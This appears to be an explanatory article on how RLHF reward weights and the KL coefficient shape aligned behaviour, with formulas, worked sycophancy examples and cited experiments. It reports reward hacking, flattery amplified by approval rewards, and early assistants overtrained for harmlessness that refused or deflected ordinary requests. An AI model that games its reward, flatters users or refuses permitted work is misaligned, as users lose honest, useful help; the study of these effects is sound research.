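# How sensitive aligned behavior is to small changes in reward weights and regularization coefficients

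## Reward weights, the KL penalty and what sensitivity means

The behavior of a chatbot such as ChatGPT depends in part on a few numbers that its developers choose. Late in training, developers score the model's responses on several qualities, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each quality has a reward weight, which sets how much its score counts. Another number, the regularization coefficient, sets the strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. Aligned behavior is the behavior developers want from this training, such as answering truthfully, refusing dangerous requests and not flattering users. Sensitivity is how much that behavior changes when these numbers change slightly.

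Sensitivity matters in practice because developers retrain often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each involved new training and often combined many minor adjustments that the company had tested separately.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that, given a question about the capital of France, continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

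Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses, from people or existing models, and train the model to reproduce those responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose method ChatGPT inherited, needed only about 10,000 such examples.

Next comes the reward model, a separate model that scores responses. People (or other AI systems) see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The usual formula turns a gap in scores into a predicted preference:

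$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two responses. The predicted probability that people prefer A is 50% when the scores are equal, about 52.5% when A scores 0.1 higher, and 73% when A scores 1 higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

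In reinforcement learning, the model then writes responses to a set of prompts, reward signals score them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals can come from a reward model, from programs that check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, or from simple rules about length or format. Recent recipes repeat and interleave the training stages. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1, for example, went through a large round of reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, then more reinforcement learning with rewards from both checkable problems and preference reward models.

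### The objective

Reinforcement learning with several reward signals and a penalty on drift seeks the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Here $x$ is a prompt from the training collection $D$, and $y$ is the policy's response to it. Each $r_i(x,y)$ is the score from one reward signal, and its reward weight $w_i$ multiplies that score before the scores are added. The $n$ signals and their weights make up the reward mixture. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average.

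In the second half of the formula, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, from which reinforcement learning starts. It is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

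The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It grows when the policy often writes responses that the reference model would rarely write. If every response the policy wrote were twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the divergence, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

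Developers accept this drawback of the KL penalty because a reward model is reliable mainly on responses like those in its training data. A policy that moves far from those responses can produce text that scores well because of the reward model's errors. Reward hacking is the general term for earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

Three settings in this formula matter for sensitivity: the weights $w_i$ that balance the objectives, the KL coefficient β, and the choice of reward models that supply the $r_i$. Although the third setting isn't numerical, a change to it can still be small in a measurable sense, for example when the old and new reward models rank nearly all pairs of responses the same way.

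### Only ratios matter

If a developer multiplies every reward weight and β by the same positive number $c$, the objective becomes $cJ(\pi)$. Every policy's total changes by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same. For example, rewards between 0 and 1 with β = 0.02 have the same best policy as those rewards rescaled to between 0 and 10 with β = 0.2. The optimum depends on the ratio of each weighted reward to β, which is the only form in which the rewards appear in the closed-form solution.

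A value of β, or a small change in it, is close to meaningless without the scale of the rewards. Two teams that both use β = 0.01 may constrain their models to very different degrees if their rewards are on different scales. The weights and the penalty are also not independent controls, since raising all the weights by 10% while leaving β alone has the same effect on the optimum as cutting β by about 9%. If a developer keeps the weights summing to one and gives a new signal a weight of 0.1, the old weights have to shrink by a tenth, which also weakens the old signals relative to the penalty.

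The equivalence is exact at the optimum but approximate in real training, which stops before reaching it. The scale of the rewards also affects the size of each update, and some algorithms change that scale. GRPO, for example, scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt and commonly normalizes rewards within that group.

### Why a small coefficient need not be a small change

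Even a coefficient of 0.001 can matter, depending on what it multiplies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end of a response, while the KL penalty is added at each token. Long responses can therefore build up a large penalty from tiny contributions.

The same KL coefficient can have a negligible effect in one setup and a large one in another. For an early Anthropic assistant, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a coefficient of 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100. The penalty was therefore typically less than 0.1 on the reward scale. By the preference formula, a reward difference of 0.1 shifts an even split to only 52.5%. They judged the penalty's effect very minor and thought it might be unnecessary.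 But suppose a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens before it answers, diverges by an average of 0.05 per token, and earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its total divergence is 500, so the same coefficient gives a penalty of 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer.

Reward weights are similarly easy to misread. A signal with a weight of 0.1 whose scores range over 50 points can have more influence than a signal with a weight of 1 whose scores range over one point. A signal that gives every response to a prompt the same score has no influence on that prompt, whatever its weight.

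Two training runs with the same β can be constrained quite differently, because the penalty's effect depends on how the code estimates the KL divergence and where it uses that estimate. The code estimates the divergence from samples because there are too many possible responses to compute it exactly. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimates, each placed either in the reward or directly in the loss (the quantity that the training algorithm minimizes). They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. When the simplest estimate is in the loss, its average effect on the model is zero, so it doesn't hold the policy back at any β. It still adds random variation, and several of those runs became unstable. Another combination led to partial or complete collapse at every β. The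 remaining two trained stably, and both scored better with a lower β. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, also found in tests on 8-billion-parameter models that the simplest estimate, when placed in the loss, enforces no regularization at any β.

A value of β has meaning only relative to a particular reference model. Some developers reset the reference during training by replacing it with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives that, in the ideal case, $k$ rounds of training with coefficient β, with the reference reset between rounds, reach the same optimum as one round with β divided by $k$. For example, ten rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one at 0.01. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower β produced equivalent scores from the reward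 model, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets.

### Reward scores, averages and conduct

Reward score and conduct can change independently. Bai and colleagues tested the link between them by splitting their human comparisons into halves and training a reward model on each. They then optimized a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for optimization gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting its errors. In a few test pairs, their reward models also scored a well-written but subtly misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance, with high confidence, so a policy could gain reward while becoming less honest.

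Averages can also hide large changes on a few prompts. Suppose the share of flattering responses across 1,000 test prompts rises by one percentage point. Every prompt may have become slightly more likely to draw flattery, or ten prompts may have gone from never drawing it to always drawing it. The second case matters more if those ten prompts come from people in distress. The KL penalty doesn't rule out the second case, because it is also an average over prompts. An average divergence of 1 can mean a divergence of 100 on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest. Zhao makes a similar point about reward models, which can predict preferences accurately overall and still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts.

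### Sensitivity, thresholds, interactions and noise

*Sensitivity* is usefully defined as the change in the rate of a behavior per unit change in a training setting. Suppose a developer adds a reward for user approval and measures how often the model endorses a user's false claim. The rate is 4%, 5% and 6% at weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then 30% at 0.4. Sensitivity is therefore one percentage point per 0.1 of weight between 0.1 and 0.3, and 24 points per 0.1 between 0.3 and 0.4. This is a *threshold effect*, in which changing a setting has little effect on behavior up to some point and a large effect past it.

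The developer goes back to a weight of 0.2, where the rate was 5%. Raising the weight to 0.3 adds one percentage point, and halving β instead adds two. If the effects add up, doing both should give 8%. If the measured rate is 20%, the extra 12 points are an *interaction*, a combined effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects. The developer can't detect it by testing one adjustment at a time.

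Finally, the developer repeats the run at 0.2 three times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance elements such as the order of the training data. The rates are 3%, 5% and 7%. This variation, called *seed noise*, could explain the whole rise from 4% to 6% but is far too small to explain 30%.

Some apparent thresholds come from how behavior is measured. Zhao notes that a pass/fail score can make smooth progress look like a jump. If a model has two possible answers and always gives the more probable one, raising the probability of the flattering answer from 45% to 55% switches the output from never flattering to always flattering. Recording probabilities alongside outcomes helps distinguish these jumps from abrupt changes in the underlying probabilities.

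Seed noise is easy to confuse with noise in the test itself. When the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, ran the same finished models through the same tests three times, the scores had standard deviations between 0.16 and 1.48 points depending on the test, according to Lambert. Averaging scores over repeated tests reduces this noise. Reducing seed noise requires training the model again, which takes far more compute, so many experiments have only one run per setting.

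The variation between random seeds differs widely from case to case, and it depends on the behavior measured as much as on the model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model on reasoning in Greek, identical except for the seed. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points, and the gap between the best and worst runs was larger than the effect of any change to data or recipe in the study. Confirming the largest of those effects, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per setting. Three runs also give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. All three runs reasoned in Greek every time, but the rate at which they failed to give an answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%.

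Results vary much less between seeds in other experiments. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models with three rules for which test cases to keep, using three seeds each. Standard deviations in the success rate were below 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one, and the ranking of the rules was the same across all seeds. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varied the political mix of the training data over eleven proportions, also with three seeds. The typical seed-to-seed deviation in how far a model agreed with Democratic positions ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training method.

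In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. They compared a reward for correct decisions alone with one that added a bonus, weighted at 0.3, for decisions that depended on the model's written reasoning. On a quality score from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.549 with the bonus and 0.520 without it. Repeating the same objective with different seeds changed the score by at least as much as this difference, so they treated the two rewards as indistinguishable.

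## When theory predicts smooth shifts and when it predicts jumps

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, which we can use to calculate how much a behavior should change when a reward weight or β changes. The calculation doesn't require training a model, so it has no seed noise. It predicts smooth change whenever β is above zero, although the change can be steep enough to look like a jump. When β is zero, the best policy can switch from one behavior to another at a single value of a weight.

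### The best policy under a KL penalty

Consider a single prompt, and let $R(y)=\sum_i w_i r_i(y)$ be the weighted total reward of response $y$. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times the exponential of (reward/β). Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

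Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Take any policy $\pi$ and work out its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]+\log Z=\log Z-\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}$$

which rearranges to $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every policy. The KL term is zero at $\pi^*$ and positive for every other policy, so $J$ is highest at $\pi^*$ and nowhere else. The proof requires a β above zero and a reward with an upper limit. *EXACT* (2026) reaches the same formula by calculus, and shows that the optimum is unique because the objective is strictly concave, meaning that it has a single peak.

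For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of $a$ over $b$ by $e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$. A reward advantage of 0.1 therefore multiplies the odds by 2.7 when β is 0.1 and by 148 when β is 0.02. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) points out that responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had in the reference model.

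### Sensitivity as a covariance

Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response shows some behavior, such as flattery, and 0 if it doesn't. The rate of the behavior, $G$, is the average of $g$ under the policy. By the formula for $\pi^*$, a small increase in the weight $w_i$ changes the log probability of each response at a rate of $(r_i(y)-\mathbb{E}[r_i])/\beta$. Responses that signal $i$ scores above the policy's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Adding up these changes over the responses that show the behavior gives the sensitivity:

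$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial w_i}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big(g(y),\,r_i(y)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when responses that show the behavior tend to score higher on signal $i$ than responses that don't. For a yes-or-no behavior, it equals $G(1-G)$ times how much higher the average score is with the behavior than without it. For many prompts, one averages the covariances computed on each prompt.

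Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a closely related identity, but their β is the inverse of the one used here: a larger value means a weaker penalty. In their notation, the change in a behavior's rate per unit of β equals the covariance of the behavior with the total reward. Replacing their β with 1/β converts it:

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial \beta}=-\frac{1}{\beta^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big(g(y),\,R(y)\big)$$

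Raising β reduces a behavior that the total reward favors and increases one that it disfavors. Each weight enters the solution only through $w_i r_i/\beta$, so the same calculation for a single weight gives the sensitivity formula above, with β in the denominator.

A signal can shift a behavior it wasn't designed to measure. For example, if flattering responses also tend to be warmer, a larger weight on warmth increases flattery. Because sensitivity includes the factor $G(1-G)$, it is close to zero when a behavior almost never or almost always occurs. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a model so confident in the correct answer that it hardly ever agrees with a user's mistake.

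The formula also limits sensitivity to at most 1/(4β) when a signal's scores range over one point, because their covariance with a yes-or-no behavior cannot exceed 1/4. At β = 0.1, increasing the weight by 0.01 can change the probability of the behavior by at most 2.5 percentage points. At β = 0.001, the limit is 250 points, which is no constraint because a probability cannot change by more than 100.

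In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) derive a version of the law for a single small training step. An objective improves if its reward has a positive covariance with the combined score under the current policy, and gets worse if it is negative. With fixed weights, this covariance is a weighted sum of the objective's covariances with each reward, so putting more weight on an easy objective can make a harder one decline when it would otherwise have improved. They show that the law still holds, under mild conditions, for the clipped updates that GRPO and similar algorithms use. In their instruction-following experiments, helpfulness had the smallest covariance with the combined score and did not improve, while obeying the stated constraints had a far larger covariance and improved.

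The covariance can change sign as the policy changes, so the law predicts only the next step. Lu and Jiang also found that the outcome depends heavily on the model. They trained models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity together, using nine methods to combine the rewards. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method while the other two scores rose. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the same procedure, only the simplest method, a fixed weighted sum, had this effect.

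### A worked example

Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 10% of its responses to a prompt. An honesty signal subtracts 0.5 from the reward of every flattering response, and an approval signal adds 1 times its weight $w$. Both signals give 0 to all other responses. A flattering response therefore has a total reward of $w-0.5$, and the solution reduces to

$$G=\frac{0.1\,e^{(w-0.5)/\beta}}{0.9+0.1\,e^{(w-0.5)/\beta}}$$

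This is the S-shaped curve that Dymetman derives for rewards with only two values. At $w=0.5$ the two signals cancel, so the model flatters 10% of the time at any β.

Now the developer raises $w$ to 0.6, which gives flattery a net reward of 0.1. The odds of flattery start at 1 to 9 (0.111), a rate of 10%. At β = 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of 2.7 to 0.302, and the rate rises to 23%. At β = 0.02, they increase by a factor of 148 to 16.5, and the rate rises to 94%.

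The covariance formula gives the slope at the starting point. At $w=0.5$ the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the slope is 0.9 per unit of weight at β = 0.1 and 4.5 at β = 0.02. For a weight increase of 0.1, straight lines with these slopes predict rates of 19% and 55%. These predictions are 4 and 39 points too low, because the slope steepens as the rate approaches 50%, where $G(1-G)$ peaks at 0.25. A straight line works well only when the change in reward is small compared with β, but here the change equals β in the first setup and is five times β in the second.

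| Approval weight $w$ | Flattery at β = 0.1 | Flattery at β = 0.02 | Flattery at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.9% | 0.07% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | Any rate (tie) |
| 0.55 | 15% | 58% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 23% | 94% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 45% | Over 99.9% | 100% |

A developer who measured sensitivity at $w=0.4$ and β = 0.02 would find almost none. Extrapolating linearly from that point gives a flattery rate of 0.8% at $w=0.6$, but the true rate is 94%. The flattery rate shows a threshold effect even though its curve is smooth.

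In this example, $w$ and β also interact. Starting from $w=0.5$ and β = 0.1, halving β alone changes nothing, because the net reward for flattery is zero. Raising $w$ to 0.6 alone adds 13 percentage points. Doing both raises flattery from 10% to 45%, so 22 of the 35 added points come from the combination.

### When the direction reverses

In the flattery example, every flattering response has the same reward. Real scores vary, and a few unusually high ones can reverse the direction of the effect as β falls. Suppose flattering responses again make up 10% of the reference model's output. Nine in ten of them score −0.1, one in ten scores +0.3, and all other responses score 0. Flattering responses score lower on average than the others, so a weak push toward reward reduces their rate to 9.5% at β = 1. The rate is still only 9.9% at β = 0.2, but it rises to 21% at β = 0.1 and 82% at β = 0.05,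 because the exponential weighting greatly increases the share of the rare high-scoring responses.

Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur. They also tested how well the average reward gap predicts the direction of change. For questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the selected responses agreed with users' mistakes more often on prompts where agreement had the higher average score, and less often on the rest.

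This supports the prediction about direction but does not test the predicted size of the change. The method also selects among finished responses rather than training a model with a KL penalty.

### The policy cliff

In the flattery example with β = 0, the best policy jumps from never flattering to always flattering as $w$ rises past 0.5. Xu (2025) proves general theorems about such jumps in *The Policy Cliff*.

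Xu treats writing as a series of actions, each of which adds a token to the text so far. The optimal value of an action is the total reward that follows if every later action is the best one, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 at each step. If each reward changes by at most δ, each optimal value changes by at most δ/(1−γ), so optimal values always change continuously with reward. With γ = 0.9, for example, a change of 0.01 in the rewards moves the values by at most 0.1.

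The best policy does not always change continuously with the reward. It does if each situation has a single best action under the current reward and all nearby rewards. Because a model chooses from a finite set of tokens, a small enough change in reward then leaves its choices unchanged.

If two actions tie for best, the policy can jump. Xu's proof adds an amount ε to the value of one tied action, then finds a reward function that produces the new values. This function differs from the original by at most ε(1+γ), but it makes the favored action the only best one, however small ε is. A policy that had chosen the other action must switch completely. A policy that had divided its probability equally among $m$ tied actions must move a fraction $(m-1)/m$ of it, which is half for two actions and 90% for ten.

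Ties in reward are common in language. Many wordings can be equally good, and a reward that checks only the final answer gives the same score to every line of reasoning that reaches it. Xu argues that these ties are why small bonuses for format or brevity can change a model's style abruptly. A developer can also use this effect deliberately, by adding a small reward to choose among responses that the main reward treats as equal.

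Entropy regularization removes the cliff. It adds a bonus, with strength α, for spreading probability over many actions. Xu proves that when no reward changes by more than δ, the probability of any set of next tokens then changes by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

The drawback is that the model sometimes chooses actions it values less. A KL penalty has the same smoothing effect on whole responses, as the covariance formula shows, but it pulls the policy toward the reference model rather than toward uniform randomness. With the penalty, equally rewarded responses keep their reference odds, and a small reward difference ε multiplies those odds by $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$, so the policy changes gradually instead of jumping.

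The slope can still be very steep. In the flattery example, the rate climbs from 10% to 90% as the net reward rises by 4.4 times β. This requires a weight increase of 0.44 at β = 0.1, 0.088 at β = 0.02, and 0.0044 at β = 0.001. A developer who tries weights in steps of 0.05 would see a jump at β = 0.001. Xu's bound becomes uninformative when α is small. With γ = 0.9 and a reward change of 0.01, it limits the shift in probability to 5 percentage points when α is 1. When α is 0.01, the limit is 500 percentage points, but a probability can't shift by more than 100. The bound also grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

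*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large-scale reasoning efforts that dropped the KL penalty. Unless training without the penalty includes an entropy bonus or something similar, the objective has no term that smooths out ties, and how far the model moves depends on the algorithm and on when training stops.

### What a small KL divergence guarantees

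Developers often monitor how far a policy has moved from the reference model. Pinsker's inequality, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses to compare policies trained on different rewards, turns that distance into a limit on behavior. For any behavior at all,

$$\big|G_{\pi}-G_{\mathrm{ref}}\big|\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

If the divergence is 0.0002, no behavior's rate can have moved by more than 1 percentage point. At 0.02 the limit is 10 points, and at 0.5 it is 50 points. From 2 upward the inequality gives no useful limit, because no rate can move by more than 100 points anyway. The divergence of Bai and colleagues' early assistant typically stayed below 100, so it could have been far above 2.

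The limit also applies only to the two models compared. If an old release and a new one each have a divergence of 0.02 from the same reference model, each is within 10 points of that model, but they can be up to 20 points apart. To limit the change between releases, a developer has to measure the divergence between the two releases.

Large changes in behavior can require little divergence. In the flattery example, going from 10% to 23% requires a divergence of 0.07, and going to 94% requires just under 2. Dymetman shows that making a behavior universal requires a divergence of at least the negative logarithm of its starting rate. That is 2.3 for a behavior that starts at 10%, 6.9 for one that starts at one in a thousand, and 13.8 for one that starts at one in a million. A policy with a divergence of 20 could therefore show a behavior in every response that the reference model showed in one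 response in a million.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A small divergence from the reference model limits how often a model behaves differently, but it doesn't always limit how much reward the model can gain by doing so. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether it does depends on how rare extreme rewards are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every $t > 0$. They prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

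The construction makes a very rare, very high reward slightly less rare. Suppose the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, with rewards above $x$ having probability $1/x^2$. Rewards above one million then occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 responses gains at least 10 in average reward, with a divergence of about 0.00015. If the distribution were light-tailed, with rewards above $x$ having probability $e^{-x}$, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10.

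When the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the average reward can rise without limit while the model is no more useful than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When the reward is heavy-tailed, the closed-form optimum is also undefined, because $Z$ is infinite at every β.

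Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Producing the best input they found in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a divergence of about 13.

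Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. Kwa and colleagues expect that future reward sources could have heavier tails, and note that a reward with a fixed upper limit prevents the problem. They also caution that the policies in the proof are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may not find them. They prove that if errors are light-tailed, lowering β can make the model arbitrarily useful, but this result assumes that a response's error is unrelated to its true quality. They think this assumption fails in practice, so even a light-tailed error can make a model worse as β falls.

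### How real training differs from the optimum

All the formulas for $\pi^*$ describe a policy that training rarely reaches. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that algorithms such as GRPO optimize stand-ins for the KL-penalized objective, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues observe that developers rarely train models to convergence. The formulas also treat the response to each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so changing its response to one can change its responses to others.

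Stopping training early can hide sensitivity to β. In Lu and Jiang's idealized update, each step changes the log-odds of two responses by the step size times the difference in their scores. A KL penalty adds a pull back toward the reference model, which *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives to be proportional to β and to the distance already moved. Early in training that distance is small, so β has little effect. In the flattery example with $w=0.6$, once the step sizes add up to 10, the flattery rate is 17% at β = 0.1 and 22% at β = 0.02. When they add up to 50, the rates are 23% and 72%. Short trial runs of this setup would make β look unimportant even though it matters in a full run.

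The reward curve may not show how far a policy is from the optimum. An identity in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), rearranged for the β used here, shows that a policy's divergence from the optimum equals its shortfall in the objective divided by β. When β is small, policies that behave very differently can therefore score almost the same. At $w=0.6$ and β = 0.02, the best policy flatters 94% of the time, but one that flatters 50% of the time scores only 0.015 lower.

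Training can also be more abrupt than the theory predicts. Dymetman shows this with a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens from a three-token vocabulary. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The ideal policy would keep the nine in their original proportions at any β, but the toy model cannot represent that policy because it chooses each token based only on the one before it. The easiest way for it to be correct was to repeat one token, and as β fell from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.1, the share of its most common sequence rose from 37% to 63% to 97%.

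Xu notes that real training is noisy because each update uses a small random sample of prompts and responses. Near a tie between two behaviors, that noise can determine which one training favors, so results should vary most between random seeds where the slope is steepest. In the flattery example at β = 0.02, noise equivalent to a reward change of 0.01 would move a flattery rate of 50% by about 12 points. At $w=0.4$, where the rate is 0.07%, the same noise would move it by about 0.05 points.

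## Shifting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness

A request for instructions on picking a lock may come from a burglar or from someone locked out of their own house. Refusing is the safest response but often the least useful. Training that puts too much weight on harmlessness produces needless refusals and evasive answers, while too much weight on helpfulness produces compliance with harmful requests.

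### Anthropic's 2022 assistant

Bai and colleagues collected separate human comparisons for the two objectives. For helpfulness, paid crowdworkers asked a model for help with text tasks and picked the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behavior (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful response.

Many of the project's early assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overtrained for harmlessness and undertrained for helpfulness. Refusing earns a very high harmlessness score and is easy to learn, since the model only has to recognize a harmful request. The data made this worse. Crowdworkers always picked the more harmful response, so the model learned what to avoid but not how to reply well to a harmful request,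 for example by explaining why it is harmful. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem.

Bai and colleagues tested the effect of the balance on their reward models, not on the assistant. They trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. Uneven mixtures reduced accuracy less in larger models. Their average accuracy was nearly flat across the middle of the range and changed steeply near the ends, whereas the accuracy of smaller models changed more gradually.

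Another experiment kept all the data and multiplied the harmlessness part of the training loss by 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Going from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest reward model and by only 1.5% in the largest, which had 52 billion parameters. An assistant trained against the largest reward model could still change more, because reinforcement learning with a small β magnifies small differences in score.

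### Weight sweeps on public data

Later experiments varied the weights when training the language model itself. Most used one of two public datasets: HH-RLHF, which contains nearly 170,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 83,000 pairs of responses with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on PKU-SafeRLHF with β = 0.05. They combined the two rewards in a fixed weighted sum, giving helpfulness a weight of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 and harmlessness the remainder. They also trained on each reward alone, equivalent to a helpfulness weight of 1 or 0, and with several other methods. The scores below come from the same reward models used in training, so they may overstate the gains.

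| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

The model trained only on harmlessness refused most prompts. The share of harmless responses differed by 60 percentage points between the two models trained on a single reward, an average of 6 points for each 0.1 change in weight. Li and colleagues plotted the four models with intermediate weights as a trade-off curve, which shows the best attainable pairs of scores on two objectives as their weights vary. They trained only one model per weight, so the curve includes no estimate of how much the scores vary between random seeds.

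*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a slightly finer grid, with helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. Chen and colleagues trained four models of about 4 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, on PKU-SafeRLHF labels. Their weights multiply two training losses computed directly from the preference pairs, without a reward model, so a step of 0.15 isn't equivalent to the same step in a reward weight. With most of the weight on harmlessness, the methods that scored highest on harmlessness typically lost a lot of helpfulness. The paper's own method, which adjusts each update when the objectives conflict, scored slightly lower on harmlessness and much higher on helpfulness.

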